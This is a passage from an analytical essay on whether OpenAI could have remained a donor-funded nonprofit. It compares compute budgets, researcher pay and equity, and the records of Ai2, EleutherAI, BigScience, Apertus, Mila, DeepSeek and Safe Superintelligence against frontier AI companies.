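| $3 billion | spring 2026 | spring 2029 | 0.8 years | on release |

With $35 million a year, OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 when it did. Including experiments and staff, GPT-3 probably cost $10 million to $12 million at rental prices, less than a quarter of what the nonprofit spent in 2018. OpenAI did not need investors' money for any language model it released before 2021, although it did need a cloud company willing to rent it a large enough cluster. It would also have had to commit to language models early and perhaps give up other expensive projects, such as the Dota player. It could not have afforded GPT-4 in 2023, because the final training run alone would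 have cost more than two years' income.

A laboratory with $100 million a year could have trained a model several times the size of GPT-3 in 2021 or 2022, and might have had something like GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at about the same time as OpenAI. It would have matched GPT-4 roughly eighteen months after OpenAI released it. With $500 million a year, it could have built GPT-4 when OpenAI did, and something comparable to GPT-4.5 by the late summer of 2026. Anthropic's history suggests that $500 million was about enough to keep up in 2023, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute that year. Anthropic was still among the leaders in 2026, but by the third quarter it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure.

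Only the laboratory with $3 billion a year could have paid for GPT-4.5 when OpenAI released it. No donor has come close to giving that much every year, so the money would have had to come from a government or customers.

The most realistic case lies between the second and third budgets. With some luck, donors might have given OpenAI about $160 million a year. A laboratory with that income would have left the frontier in the spring of 2023, just as GPT-4 came out, and become marginal in the spring of 2026. If it had spent as large a share of its money on experiments as OpenAI did, both dates would come earlier, perhaps by most of a year. If it had learned from its rivals as quickly as Z.ai seems to have, it could have stayed near the frontier for longer.

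A slower race would not have helped the laboratory much. If, without a commercial OpenAI, the leaders' spending had only doubled each year after March 2023, they would have been spending less than half as much on their largest runs in December 2026. But the $160 million laboratory's lag behind them would have been only two or three months shorter.

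## Whether a nonprofit could have kept its researchers

The budgets in the last section assume that a donor-funded OpenAI would have had people able to use its computers. When Sutskever asked Musk for more processors in July 2017, he also wrote that the laboratory was "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". He wanted to increase its staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020, and any of them could have left for a richer employer.

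A charity has no owners, so it cannot give its staff shares. A technology company can grant them without spending cash. The shares may end up worth far more than a salary, and staff usually earn them over several years, so people who leave early give some up. OpenAI's founders spent the laboratory's first years looking for a substitute for shares.

### Pay without shares

The first offer letters, in November 2015, included a salary of $175,000 and 0.25 percent of each group of startups that Y Combinator funded while the researcher was at OpenAI. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers". The next day, OpenAI raised all the founding salaries by $100,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore rival offers.

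By February 2016 new recruits were getting $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000, which they could take as stock in Y Combinator or SpaceX. Brockman assumed they could not sell the stock for eight years and discounted it by 20 percent a year, so $125,000 bought stock he expected to be worth about $750,000 after eight years (125,000 ÷ 0.8⁸). This gave researchers a chance of getting rich that did not depend on OpenAI making money. But the stock had to come from Altman's and Musk's other companies, and OpenAI could hardly have kept offering SpaceX shares after Musk left.

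Brockman also gave Musk a list of what other companies were paying. The table compares Brockman's figures with the pay reported in the tax filings that ProPublica publishes. The figure for Sutskever's alternative comes from his 2026 testimony, as reported by Wang.

| Researcher | Alternative, per year | Pay at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $6 million (Google) | $1.9 million in 2016, $748,908 in 2017, $175,000 in 2018 |
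| Wojciech Zaremba | about $1.25 million (Facebook, verbal offer) | $508,584 in 2017 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 (Google, mostly stock) | $808,243 in 2016, from March |
| John Schulman | $250,000 (DeepMind) | $275,000 in 2016, $718,728 in 2017 |

Sutskever and Zaremba took a third to two-fifths of what a company would have paid them, and Sutskever's pay later fell much further. Schulman took no cut. Goodfellow had told Brockman that money was not his main concern but that he wanted to be able to buy a house in the Bay Area. Siviq's copy of the 2016 filing lists Goodfellow's base pay as $208,243 and his total as $808,243. The $600,000 difference matches the yearly value of his Google stock, so OpenAI seems to have replaced one year of it with cash. Metz (2018) reports in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* that Goodfellow went back to Google after 11 months.

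Matching shares with cash was expensive. OpenAI's wage bill rose from $6.7 million in 2016 to $14.6 million in 2017, and six researchers received about a quarter of the 2017 total. The wage bill then fell to $13.2 million in 2018, although the staff grew from about 55 in mid-2017 to about 100 by early 2019. Average pay must have fallen, either because OpenAI hired more junior people or because it stopped paying large signing bonuses. Either way, OpenAI grew as a nonprofit without matching the best offers.

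### How much the mission was worth

Sutskever told Metz in 2018 that he had turned down "multiple times the dollar amount" he accepted, and that others had done the same. In a draft of the launch announcement, Musk wrote that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" and that he hoped the goal and the structure would matter more to the best people.

Joshua Achiam's career is better evidence than the founders' statements, because he had no say in OpenAI's structure. He arrived as an intern in September 2017 and took a permanent job that December. In between, the founders told almost all the staff that there would be no for-profit company. As a young researcher with a doctorate in AI from Berkeley, he could easily have found work at a company that offered shares.

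Brockman was defending a stake worth almost $30 billion when he testified in 2026 that "compensation was certainly secondary to the mission" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In August 2017, while choosing between a nonprofit and a for-profit, he had asked in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?", according to Local News Matters. His low salary is also misleading, because Altman gave him a $10 million share of the Altman family office in 2017, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*. Musk's wealth manager warned that this would give Brockman "a greater allegiance" to Altman. A rich patron can make up for missing shares, but the researchers he pays may become loyal to him rather than to the laboratory.

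Brockman also provides the best evidence against relying on the mission. On 31 January 2018 he wrote to Musk, "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp." He was defending his management to an unhappy donor, and it suited him to blame departures on pay, which Musk could fix with more money. But Metz describes departures that a larger salary might not have prevented. Karpathy left to run AI at Tesla, and Pieter Abbeel and two other researchers left to start a robotics company. Altman testified that Musk had demotivated important researchers by ranking their accomplishments. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) adds that, by Altman's account, Musk's departure raised morale among staff who disliked his "hardcore" style.

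Still, Brockman had seen recruits hesitate over money. Andrew Tulloch, who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, was "very close to saying yes" in February 2016 but worried about the size of the pay cut. Even with its full bonus, the standard offer would have paid him $500,000 a year less. Brockman also thought OpenAI might have lost an intern because it paid $9,000 a month and Google paid about $11,000. Musk answered that OpenAI should pay whatever it took, because otherwise it would "get whipped by Deepmind".

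The mission persuaded some excellent researchers to accept less than half their market pay, though perhaps not for long. Part of the mission's appeal came from openness. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". A nonprofit that stopped publishing its methods to avoid helping Google would have given up one of the few things it could offer researchers that Google did not.

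### What shares changed after 2019

When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in March 2019, one reason it gave was to offer employees "startup-like equity". The combined ordinary pay of Schulman and Sutskever hardly changed that year. Schulman's fell from $541,667 in 2018 to about $467,000 in 2019, counting pay from both the nonprofit and the new company, while Sutskever's rose from $175,000 to about $263,000. The new company could therefore offer staff a share of its future value, as its rivals did, while keeping its wage bill down.

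That share turned out to be enormous. Brockman had paid nothing for his stake, and Sutskever's was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. Achiam's equity is a better guide to what early employees gained. He agreed under questioning that it had been worth more than $10 million, and the lawyer did not ask about a higher figure. If OpenAI had stayed a nonprofit, he would have given up a similar sum by staying there instead of moving to a successful startup.

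All three men joined OpenAI before it had shares, and nobody then expected the company to be worth $852 billion, so their fortunes do not show that it needed shares to recruit in 2019. Shares probably mattered more for keeping people once rivals began bidding for staff who had built successful language models, because an employee with unsold shares in a fast-growing company has much more to lose by leaving than a charity employee, who gives up only a salary.

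Shares also gave the staff a reason to protect the company's value. Within days after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to resign en masse and Microsoft offered to hire them into a new subsidiary, according to CTech. The employees had been about to sell shares, and a collapse would have cost many of them a great deal of money. But they may also have been loyal to Altman, or angry that the board explained so little. Sutskever voted to remove Altman despite his own large stake, though he soon changed his mind.

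Staff at a donor-funded laboratory could also have threatened to resign together, and they would have found it easier to follow through because they had no shares to lose. But fewer of them would have had a reason to make the threat, because dismissing the chief executive would not have put their savings at risk. Equity therefore probably made OpenAI's staff less likely to leave individually but more likely to act together against the board.

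### Competition for researchers in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fore (2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). For roughly 4,000 employees, that comes to $6 billion, which is about 46 percent of the company's revenue and more than 40 times all the donations the nonprofit ever received. The average includes staff who do no research, and Fore reports that research scientists at well-established startups can get stock grants of $2 million to $4 million.

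Salaries are a much smaller problem. Many jobs at OpenAI start at a little over $200,000 before equity, and the laboratory paid several researchers around $400,000 in 2018, when it was a nonprofit. Donors could pay salaries like these, but the $6 billion came from diluting the existing owners' shares, and a charity would have had to find the same amount in cash.

Pay is lower outside California. In China, the usual package for working researchers at large AI companies is 2 million to 3 million yuan, or roughly $280,000 to $420,000, according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) reports that researchers in Israel earn up to 90,000 shekels a month, or more than $300,000 a year, plus stock options. Chinese companies have stayed fairly close to the frontier while paying most of their researchers about what the nonprofit OpenAI paid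 its senior ones. An OpenAI with offices outside San Francisco might have managed something similar, although it could not have offered stock options.

The Chinese report also describes a small group of specialists no charity could compete for. A few people at each company earn more than 100 million yuan a year, and a recruiter estimates that only about 200 people in China can lead a large training run. These specialists know which data to mix and which methods fail at scale, and they can learn this only at the few companies with clusters of 10,000 chips or more. One full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, so preventing a single mistake may justify several very large salaries. A laboratory without such a cluster cannot train these specialists and would have to hire them from companies that have one.

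High pay does not guarantee loyalty either. The startup Thinking Machines Lab lost four of its co-founders within a year, and Google lost the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), another Chinese report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly warned his staff that more and more people were joining for the money rather than the mission. A donor-funded laboratory would have lost applicants who wanted to be rich, but those who came would have been more likely to care about its purpose.

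There is little good evidence on how well nonprofit AI laboratories and public institutes hire and keep people now. The evidence from universities is mostly discouraging. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, by Frazier and the economist Bharat Chandar (2026), describes friends and colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas for AI companies. Anthropic also recruited Jelani Nelson, who led computer science at Berkeley. Frazier and Chandar chose to stay, but two people who chose to write about staying are not a representative sample. Universities are also an imperfect comparison because they offer tenure and teaching, which OpenAI would not have offered, and usually have less compute than even a modest donor-funded laboratory would have had.

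Frazier points to access to the most advanced models as an attraction other than pay. Researchers at the leading companies use models months ahead of those available to the public, and at OpenAI the median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. Someone who cares only about the science, or only about safety, may therefore want to work at one of these companies. OpenAI could offer this attraction as a nonprofit in 2018, when its Dota-playing system was among the best in the field, but would have lost it once it fell behind.

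### Which jobs donors could have paid for

Brockman wanted 900 staff by the end of 2020. At $175,000 each, the salary in the first offer letters, they would have cost $158 million a year, almost all of the $160 million that OpenAI might have raised with some luck. Sutskever's plan for 200 people was realistic. At $300,000 each, the standard 2016 offer with its full bonus, they would have cost $60 million and left $100 million for compute and everything else. But donors actually gave roughly $35 million a year, and a third of that would have paid for about 40 people at $300,000 each.

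OpenAI would probably have had no trouble finding leaders, because people who are already rich can afford to run a charity. Altman has no equity in the company and earned $76,001 in 2024, but Fore also cites an estimate that he is worth $3.1 billion. Founders like Sutskever, who believed strongly in the mission but were not yet rich, would have been harder to keep after 2022, when investors would gladly have paid them to start a company.

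A nonprofit would have had its best chance of recruiting among young researchers. On launch day, Musk advised the team to hire brilliant people who had not finished their degrees, before they made a breakthrough. A donor-funded OpenAI could have kept doing this, since $300,000 and a good cluster compare well with a doctoral stipend or a junior academic post. It would have lost many of them after two or three years, once their work had made them valuable. Professors could also have come on leave or part-time, as Abbeel did from Berkeley, later returning to OpenAI as a part-time adviser.

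Safety and policy staff would have been easier to recruit than engineers, at least at first. In 2020 the nonprofit paid one policy researcher $190,289, with no pay recorded from the for-profit side. OpenAI's independence would have helped such staff professionally, because governments and other laboratories might have trusted their advice more. But safety researchers who needed the most capable models would have had a reason to leave once those models were at other laboratories.

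That leaves the engineers who run the largest training runs. OpenAI had enough of them for GPT-3, and until about 2021 few other employers had much use for their experience. After that, a donor-funded laboratory could have kept perhaps ten, at $2 million a year each in cash, for an eighth of the $160 million budget. It would have had to publish the highest salaries in its tax filings, where donors and lower-paid colleagues could read them. Ten engineers might have been enough to train one good model at a time, but losing two or three could have delayed it by months. The dates in the last section, including the eighteen months that a $100 million laboratory would have needed to match GPT-4, are therefore somewhat optimistic.

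## What became of laboratories that stayed nonprofit or academic

Several real laboratories have relied on gifts, grants or borrowed computers. Their records are a useful check on these estimates for a hypothetical one, although none of them started from OpenAI's position in 2017. The closest match is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle a year before OpenAI. Its mission was to advance AI for humanity's benefit, as O'Brien reports in *AI nonprofit CEO says closed nature of most artificial intelligence research hinders innovation* (2025). It has no shareholders, and since early 2024 it has released its own general language models under the name OLMo.

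### The Allen Institute for AI

Ai2 has been much richer than OpenAI's nonprofit was in its years as a laboratory. According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, it spent $44 million in 2021, $97 million in 2022, $111 million in 2023 and $145 million in 2024. Contributions made up at least 99 percent of its revenue each year and totaled $470 million over the four years, about three and a half times what OpenAI's nonprofit raised from all its donors.

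Donors can therefore give an AI laboratory more than $100 million a year. But Ai2 has always relied mainly on Allen's fortune, first through his companies and then, after his death in 2018, through his estate. Musk had promised to be this kind of patron to OpenAI. Ai2 also paid well for a charity. In 2024 its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, earned $2.1 million, and five other people each earned more than $750,000.

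Ai2 spent very little of its budget on its largest training run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. It took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, including restarts after crashes. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, less than 2 percent of what Ai2 had spent in 2024. The earlier calculations assumed that a laboratory would spend a fifth of its budget on its largest run. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82 percent of a training effort, which would bring the model's total cost to about $15 million.

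Ai2 spent the rest of its money on many other projects. It released 111 models in 2024, according to GeekWire's *What's next for the Allen Institute for AI* (2025), and it also works on cancer, climate, conservation and robotics. Because the nonprofit's programme is so broad, its record probably understates what a laboratory focused mainly on building the best model could do with $145 million a year.

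One way to measure OLMo's distance from the frontier is to find when a leading company first published a similar score. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an improved version released in December 2025, scored 80.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. OpenAI had reported about 74 percent for o1 in September 2024. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, OLMo's 57.5 percent falls between the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in May and June 2024. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, OLMo scored 86.4 percent, the same as OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in March 2023.

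The lag was therefore a little over a year in competition mathematics, eighteen months in science and almost three years in general knowledge. These comparisons are rough because each developer runs the tests differently. MMLU probably exaggerates the lag, since the best models' scores were clustered near 90 percent. Even so, OLMo's lag on every test was shorter than the spending formula predicts. With falling costs included, the formula puts a $2.75 million run a little over three years behind the leader at that date.

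Nathan Lambert, who helped build OLMo, was less impressed by it. He worked on post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he writes that the models were obviously far from the frontier, even compared with others of the same size. Ettinger and colleagues' results partly support him. Qwen 3, a model of the same size that the Chinese company Alibaba had released that spring, did better than OLMo on the science questions and on two of the three coding tests, though Alibaba had trained it on about six times as much text. Lambert also says that Ai2 was too slow to react to reasoning models and had hoped to release OLMo 3 by July 2025.

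Ai2 got closer to the leaders when it started from a company's model. O'Brien reports that Ai2's Tülu 3 405B rivalled models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek on several benchmarks in early 2025. Ai2 made Tülu by doing its own post-training on Llama 3.1, after Meta had paid for the expensive pretraining and released the weights.

### When the donor's priorities changed

Farhadi left Ai2 in March 2026 because he wanted to work at the frontier of large-scale AI. Ai2's chairman, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Hilf said the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of philanthropic money. Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi for Mustafa Suleyman's Superintelligence team, along with Ai2's chief operating officer and two senior researchers, including Hanna Hajishirzi, a leader of the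 OLMo project.

Money probably played a part in a less direct way. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* cites unnamed people familiar with the situation who said that Ai2's main backer, the Fund for Science and Technology, was going to stop covering Ai2's overall yearly costs and ask for proposals instead. The fund, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen had left instructions to create, was also expected to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's work and mission had not changed and that the fund was still developing its strategies.

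The fund's reported preference is understandable given its size. If it paid out 5 percent a year, it would have about $155 million for all its causes, while the largest training runs of 2026 cost around a billion dollars each, roughly a third of the entire fund. Donors can change a laboratory's goals just as investors can, and a donor-funded OpenAI would have faced the same question from its donors, probably around 2023, when GPT-4 cost more than it could afford.

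Ai2 has kept operating since Farhadi left, when it had about 200 staff and full funding for its 2026 programmes. It holds a five-year, $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia for open models in science. Nvidia supplied $77 million of that, so even this public project gets half its money from a chip company. The new computing cluster funded by the award began operating in May 2026, and Iz Beltagy, a member of the original OLMo team, returned to help lead the research.

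But Ai2 now does less to compete with the leading general models. On 30 November 2026, it released Olmicro, a set of five language models for studying how capabilities develop during training. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as OLMo 3. The monthly headlines in Ai2's *Newsletter archive* for 2026 are mostly about robots, web agents, climate and partnerships. In November, Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Lambert thinks that fully open post-training methods are about as far behind as they have ever been, and that the gap is still growing. If he is right, Ai2 in late 2026 is a marginal laboratory in model quality, or soon will be.

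### Volunteers and public supercomputers

EleutherAI had far fewer resources. It began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 and publish the result. Google lent them chips for their first models, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided 96 graphics processors for the largest, GPT-NeoX-20B. When they released it in February 2022, GPT-3 was about twenty months old, nearly nine times as large and generally better.

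EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute in 2023, with gifts from technology companies, and shifted from large models towards research on how models work. Its Pythia models of that year had at most 12 billion parameters, and Ai2 designed Olmicro for the same purpose, using more modern methods. A handful of mostly unpaid people had come within about two years of OpenAI on borrowed machines. Their later retreat is weak evidence of how a laboratory with a payroll would have fared, though it suggests that gifts of spare computing time do not grow as fast as models do.

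The company Hugging Face organised BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers. Their model, BLOOM, could write in 46 human languages and had 176 billion parameters, almost exactly as many as GPT-3. They trained it between March and July 2022 on 384 chips of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, with a public grant of about €3 million.

Cottier and colleagues note that BLOOM's final training run used 37 percent of the project's energy, which implies that it accounted for about $1.2 million of the grant. Renting the same computers would have cost about $2 million. Meta trained a model of nearly the same size that year, OPT-175B, and its logbook lists a cost of $1.98 million. The public project was therefore about as efficient as one of the richest companies in the world. But BLOOM came out more than two years after OpenAI published GPT-3, and it was generally weaker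 in English. GPT-4 followed eight months after BLOOM, and its final run cost about forty times as much. BigScience had organised itself around one model and one grant, and it had no way of paying for a successor on that scale.

The Swiss model Apertus is a more recent attempt. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. They used up to 4,096 of the centre's chips, and training the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, took about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, more than five times as many as OLMo 3 needed. That much computation would cost roughly $10 million at the price Ettinger and colleagues assume.

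Apertus nevertheless scored far below OLMo 3.1 on all but one of the tests in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison. It got 70 percent on MMLU, about what OpenAI had reported for GPT-3.5, a model from nearly three years earlier. In the 2025 mathematics competition it solved almost none of the problems, while OLMo got 78 percent. Part of the difference is that the Swiss team wanted a model that covered more than a thousand languages and respected website owners' objections to the use of their text, and English tests measure neither. Ai2 had also trained OLMo to reason at length before answering, which the Swiss team had not done with Apertus. But the comparison suggests that among publicly funded laboratories, methods and data can matter more than a fivefold difference in compute.

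Another model in the same comparison, K2-V2, comes from a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi and is about the same size as Apertus. It scored close to OLMo 3.1 on most tests and slightly above it on general knowledge. So a university funded by a rich government can now match the best American nonprofit, but it is still well behind the companies.

### Laboratories that did not try to lead

Mila, a research institute in Montreal, has excellent researchers, steady public money and no plan to build the largest models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who advised OpenAI at its launch, built it up from his university group. In 2017 the Canadian government committed 125 million Canadian dollars to a national AI strategy centred on three institutes, including Mila. Mila also has support from Quebec and several companies.

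Bengio's group had as much scientific talent as any university in the world. In 2014 its members published an early version of the attention mechanism, on which all the large language models discussed here depend. Mila has nevertheless trained no general model near the frontier. Professors and doctoral students choose their own subjects there, and no one can direct most of them to work on a single large system for two years. Some of them work on large systems built elsewhere, and one of the core contributors to OLMo 3 was a Mila researcher. Mila's record suggests that talent alone does not produce leading models. It is weak evidence about the importance of money, because Mila's members were not trying to do what OpenAI did.

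In June 2025 Bengio launched a separate nonprofit, LawZero, with about $30 million from donors including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. LawZero aims to build a "Scientist AI", Bengio's term for a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. Such a system could act as a check on systems that do. Bengio planned to start from other organisations' open-weight models.

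LawZero's founding gifts are smaller than OpenAI's budget for 2018 alone, even though its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is among the most cited scientists alive and the public takes AI far more seriously than it did then. Donors who care about AI risk still give a new laboratory tens of millions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions, which fits the lower estimate of what OpenAI could have raised. But Bengio did not ask for enough money to build a frontier model, so nobody knows whether donors would have given that much.

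### Who builds the large models

Individual laboratories could all be unlucky or badly run, so figures for the whole field are useful. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) compared companies with universities on their research inputs, such as people and computing power, and on their results. It used model size to estimate computing power. Industry built 11 percent of the largest models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. About a fifth of new American AI PhDs went into industry in 2004, compared with about 70 percent in 2020. Thompson told MIT Sloan that one might worry about academics being priced out, and that this was "in fact happening".

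*Who is leading in AI* (2023) reaches the same view from data on compute, attributing almost all of the most compute-intensive training runs to industry. It also notes that articles with company authors receive about twice as many citations as those without, so industry led in more than the size of its training runs. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* adds that companies also have greater access to data. These accounts are all descriptive and compare rich companies with universities that had little money for computers, so they cannot separate the effect of being a nonprofit from the effect of being poor.

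The gap in equipment is very large. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) works out what academic groups can train with hardware they might buy. For $40,000, a group can buy eight gaming-grade graphics processors and train Pythia-1B, one of EleutherAI's small models, in 30 days. A machine with eight H100s costs $250,000 and trains the same model in four days.

The $250,000 machine would need about 3,500 years for a training run as large as Grok 4's. Its owner can still test ideas on billion-parameter models, which yields many useful results, but can't use the machine to find out how a frontier model behaves. Academic groups also tend to lack engineers who specialise in the hardware, so donated chips would solve only part of the problem.

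The newest figures come from Stanford HAI, which uses Epoch AI's list of notable models. Companies produced 87 of the 95 models from 2025, companies and universities together produced five, universities alone produced one, and other kinds of organisation produced the remaining two. Tsinghua University in Beijing is credited on four models, so most of them must have been joint work.

Anthropic quickly overtook Ai2 in Epoch AI's list of notable models. Between 2014 and 2025 Ai2 produced 12 and Anthropic produced 13, although Anthropic did not exist for the first seven of those years. In 2025 Ai2 had one and Anthropic had seven. However, Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, for reasons such as record performance, historical importance and frequent citation. A nonprofit's model that trails the leaders can easily fail to qualify, so the list measures prominence at the frontier more than the amount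 of work nonprofits do.

### Money without products

Most of the laboratories above had neither products nor much money. Two others had money and did not depend on selling anything, so they help show whether a laboratory needs products or money.

DeepSeek is the more successful. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded. It took no outside investment in its first two years. It offered a free chatbot and charged developers for access to its models, but its budget did not depend on that income. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, roughly matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, was about as good as o1. According to Quartz's summary of Stanford's AI Index, R1 briefly matched the American models. By March 2026, Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese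 one by 2.7 percentage points.

DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which led many people to conclude that frontier models had become cheap, covers only the final training of V3, from the first pass over the data to the last adjustments. The figure is based on 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. DeepSeek said clearly that it excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries and the price of buying chips. If the final run took between a tenth and a quarter of DeepSeek's research compute, roughly the range Denain and Wu found at OpenAI and MiniMax, all of that compute would have cost between $22 million and $56 million. High-Flyer had also spent about a billion yuan (about $150 million) on an earlier cluster of 10,000 chips.

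Final training runs alone explain very little about how these laboratories compare. The table uses rental prices and measures each lag by the same rough method used for OLMo.

| Model | Released | Who paid | Final run | Lag behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | companies lending computers | under $0.5 million | more than 20 months |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | French government | about $2 million | more than 2 years |
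| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | hedge fund | $5.6 million | about 7 months |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | Swiss public institutions | about $10 million | nearly 3 years |
| OLMo 3 32B | late 2025 | Allen's fortune, public award | $2.75 million | 1 to 3 years |

DeepSeek's final training run cost only twice as much as OLMo 3's and about half as much as Apertus's, yet its model was far closer to the leaders. DeepSeek had a staff working mainly on one line of models and enough chips of its own to try many designs before choosing one. A donor-funded OpenAI with $160 million a year could have afforded all of that. It would have been following the leaders, as DeepSeek was, and could have learned from whatever they published.

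DeepSeek is a poor model for a charity in another respect, because Liang owns most of it and has the kind of control that Sutskever and Brockman refused to give Musk in 2017. It does show that a laboratory can come close to the frontier without customers if one very rich person keeps funding it. DeepSeek also paid lower salaries than a laboratory in San Francisco would, and OpenAI suspected it of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

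Safe Superintelligence is a test of whether investors will fund research without products. Sutskever started the company in June 2024 with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy, and announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion the following spring, at a valuation of $32 billion. This $3 billion, raised in less than a year, is more than twenty times what OpenAI's nonprofit raised in all its years as a laboratory.

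Investors would probably not have accepted Sutskever's terms in 2018. By the time he sought money for Safe Superintelligence, he was famous for his part in ChatGPT, and investors had seen what a stake in OpenAI was worth. But his success weakens one part of OpenAI's defence. A laboratory that needs investors does not necessarily need customers, at least for a few years, so taking capped investment in 2019 did not by itself commit OpenAI to products. Safe Superintelligence's investors still expect to be repaid eventually, and they could lose patience.

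The company's achievements are hard to judge because, by the end of 2025, it had released no model and published no results that outsiders could use to compare it with the frontier. Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that its research compute was closer to its rivals' than their budgets suggest, because they spend so much on serving customers. That agrees with what is known about OpenAI's spending, although the company's $3 billion in total is much less than OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025 alone. Gross, one of the founders, left for Meta in the summer of 2025 despite having a large stake in a company with no distractions.

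### Whether these laboratories are a fair sample

OpenAI in 2017 had advantages that most of these laboratories never had. Sutskever was already one of the best-known researchers in deep learning, the two famous co-chairs could reach almost any billionaire in California, and the whole staff wanted to build AGI. EleutherAI started with volunteers, and BigScience with a temporary grant. OpenAI would probably have done better than either if it had remained a nonprofit, so their fate is a poor guide to what would have happened to it.

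This excuse is much weaker for Ai2. It spent $44 million in 2021, more than the $29 million OpenAI spent in 2017, and it had the talent too. In early 2018 researchers from Ai2 and the University of Washington published ELMo, for a few months the most influential language model in the world. OpenAI's first GPT came out four months later. Ai2 was therefore level with OpenAI or slightly ahead at a time when a leading language model cost very little, and it had a multibillionaire behind it. OpenAI then made each new GPT model much larger than the last, while Ai2 did not release its first OLMo until 2024. Ai2 could have found the money for GPT-3, so the two laboratories diverged between 2018 and 2020 mainly because they chose to work on different things.

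The sample has another bias that is harder to correct. Groups that badly want to be at the frontier tend to stop being nonprofit or academic, and then count as companies. OpenAI did this in 2019. Z.ai grew out of a research group at Tsinghua, two of EleutherAI's founders left to start a company in 2022, and Ai2's leading model builders went to Microsoft. The laboratories that remain are disproportionately those whose leaders preferred to do something else. Their distance from the frontier partly reflects that preference, so it does not show the limit of what a determined charity could reach.

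But so many departures are evidence that gifts and grants could not fund this work, because most of the people who left had reached that conclusion and knew their laboratories' finances well. Some probably also wanted shares, and nobody knows how many would have stayed if a donor had offered them a billion dollars.

DeepSeek proves that a laboratory without customers can get within a year of the leaders, but we can't estimate the odds from one success. DeepSeek is famous because it succeeded, while other rich people have paid for AI research that led to nothing comparable, and hardly anyone has heard of their work.

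Ai2's lag of one to three years is probably close to the worst plausible outcome for OpenAI, because OpenAI would have put far more than 2 percent of its budget into its largest run. DeepSeek's lag of seven months is close to the best, since matching it would have required a patron as rich and steady as Liang. Musk had the money, but he had stopped paying by the end of 2017.

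## How laboratories without leading models influence AI

A laboratory can have at least three kinds of influence on AI. It influences methods if other laboratories build their models with techniques it invented. It influences safety practice if companies test, release or monitor their models differently because of its work. It influences law and public opinion if it changes what officials and voters believe about AI. OpenAI did not distinguish between these kinds when it claimed that advocacy is insufficient without cutting-edge models. It had some influence of each kind before it had investors.

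### OpenAI's influence as a nonprofit

On 20 July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had "directly used one of our algorithms" to teach simulated bodies a kind of parkour. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) rewarded the bodies simply for moving forward, and the bodies learned to run, jump and crouch past obstacles. The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) published the same month in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*.

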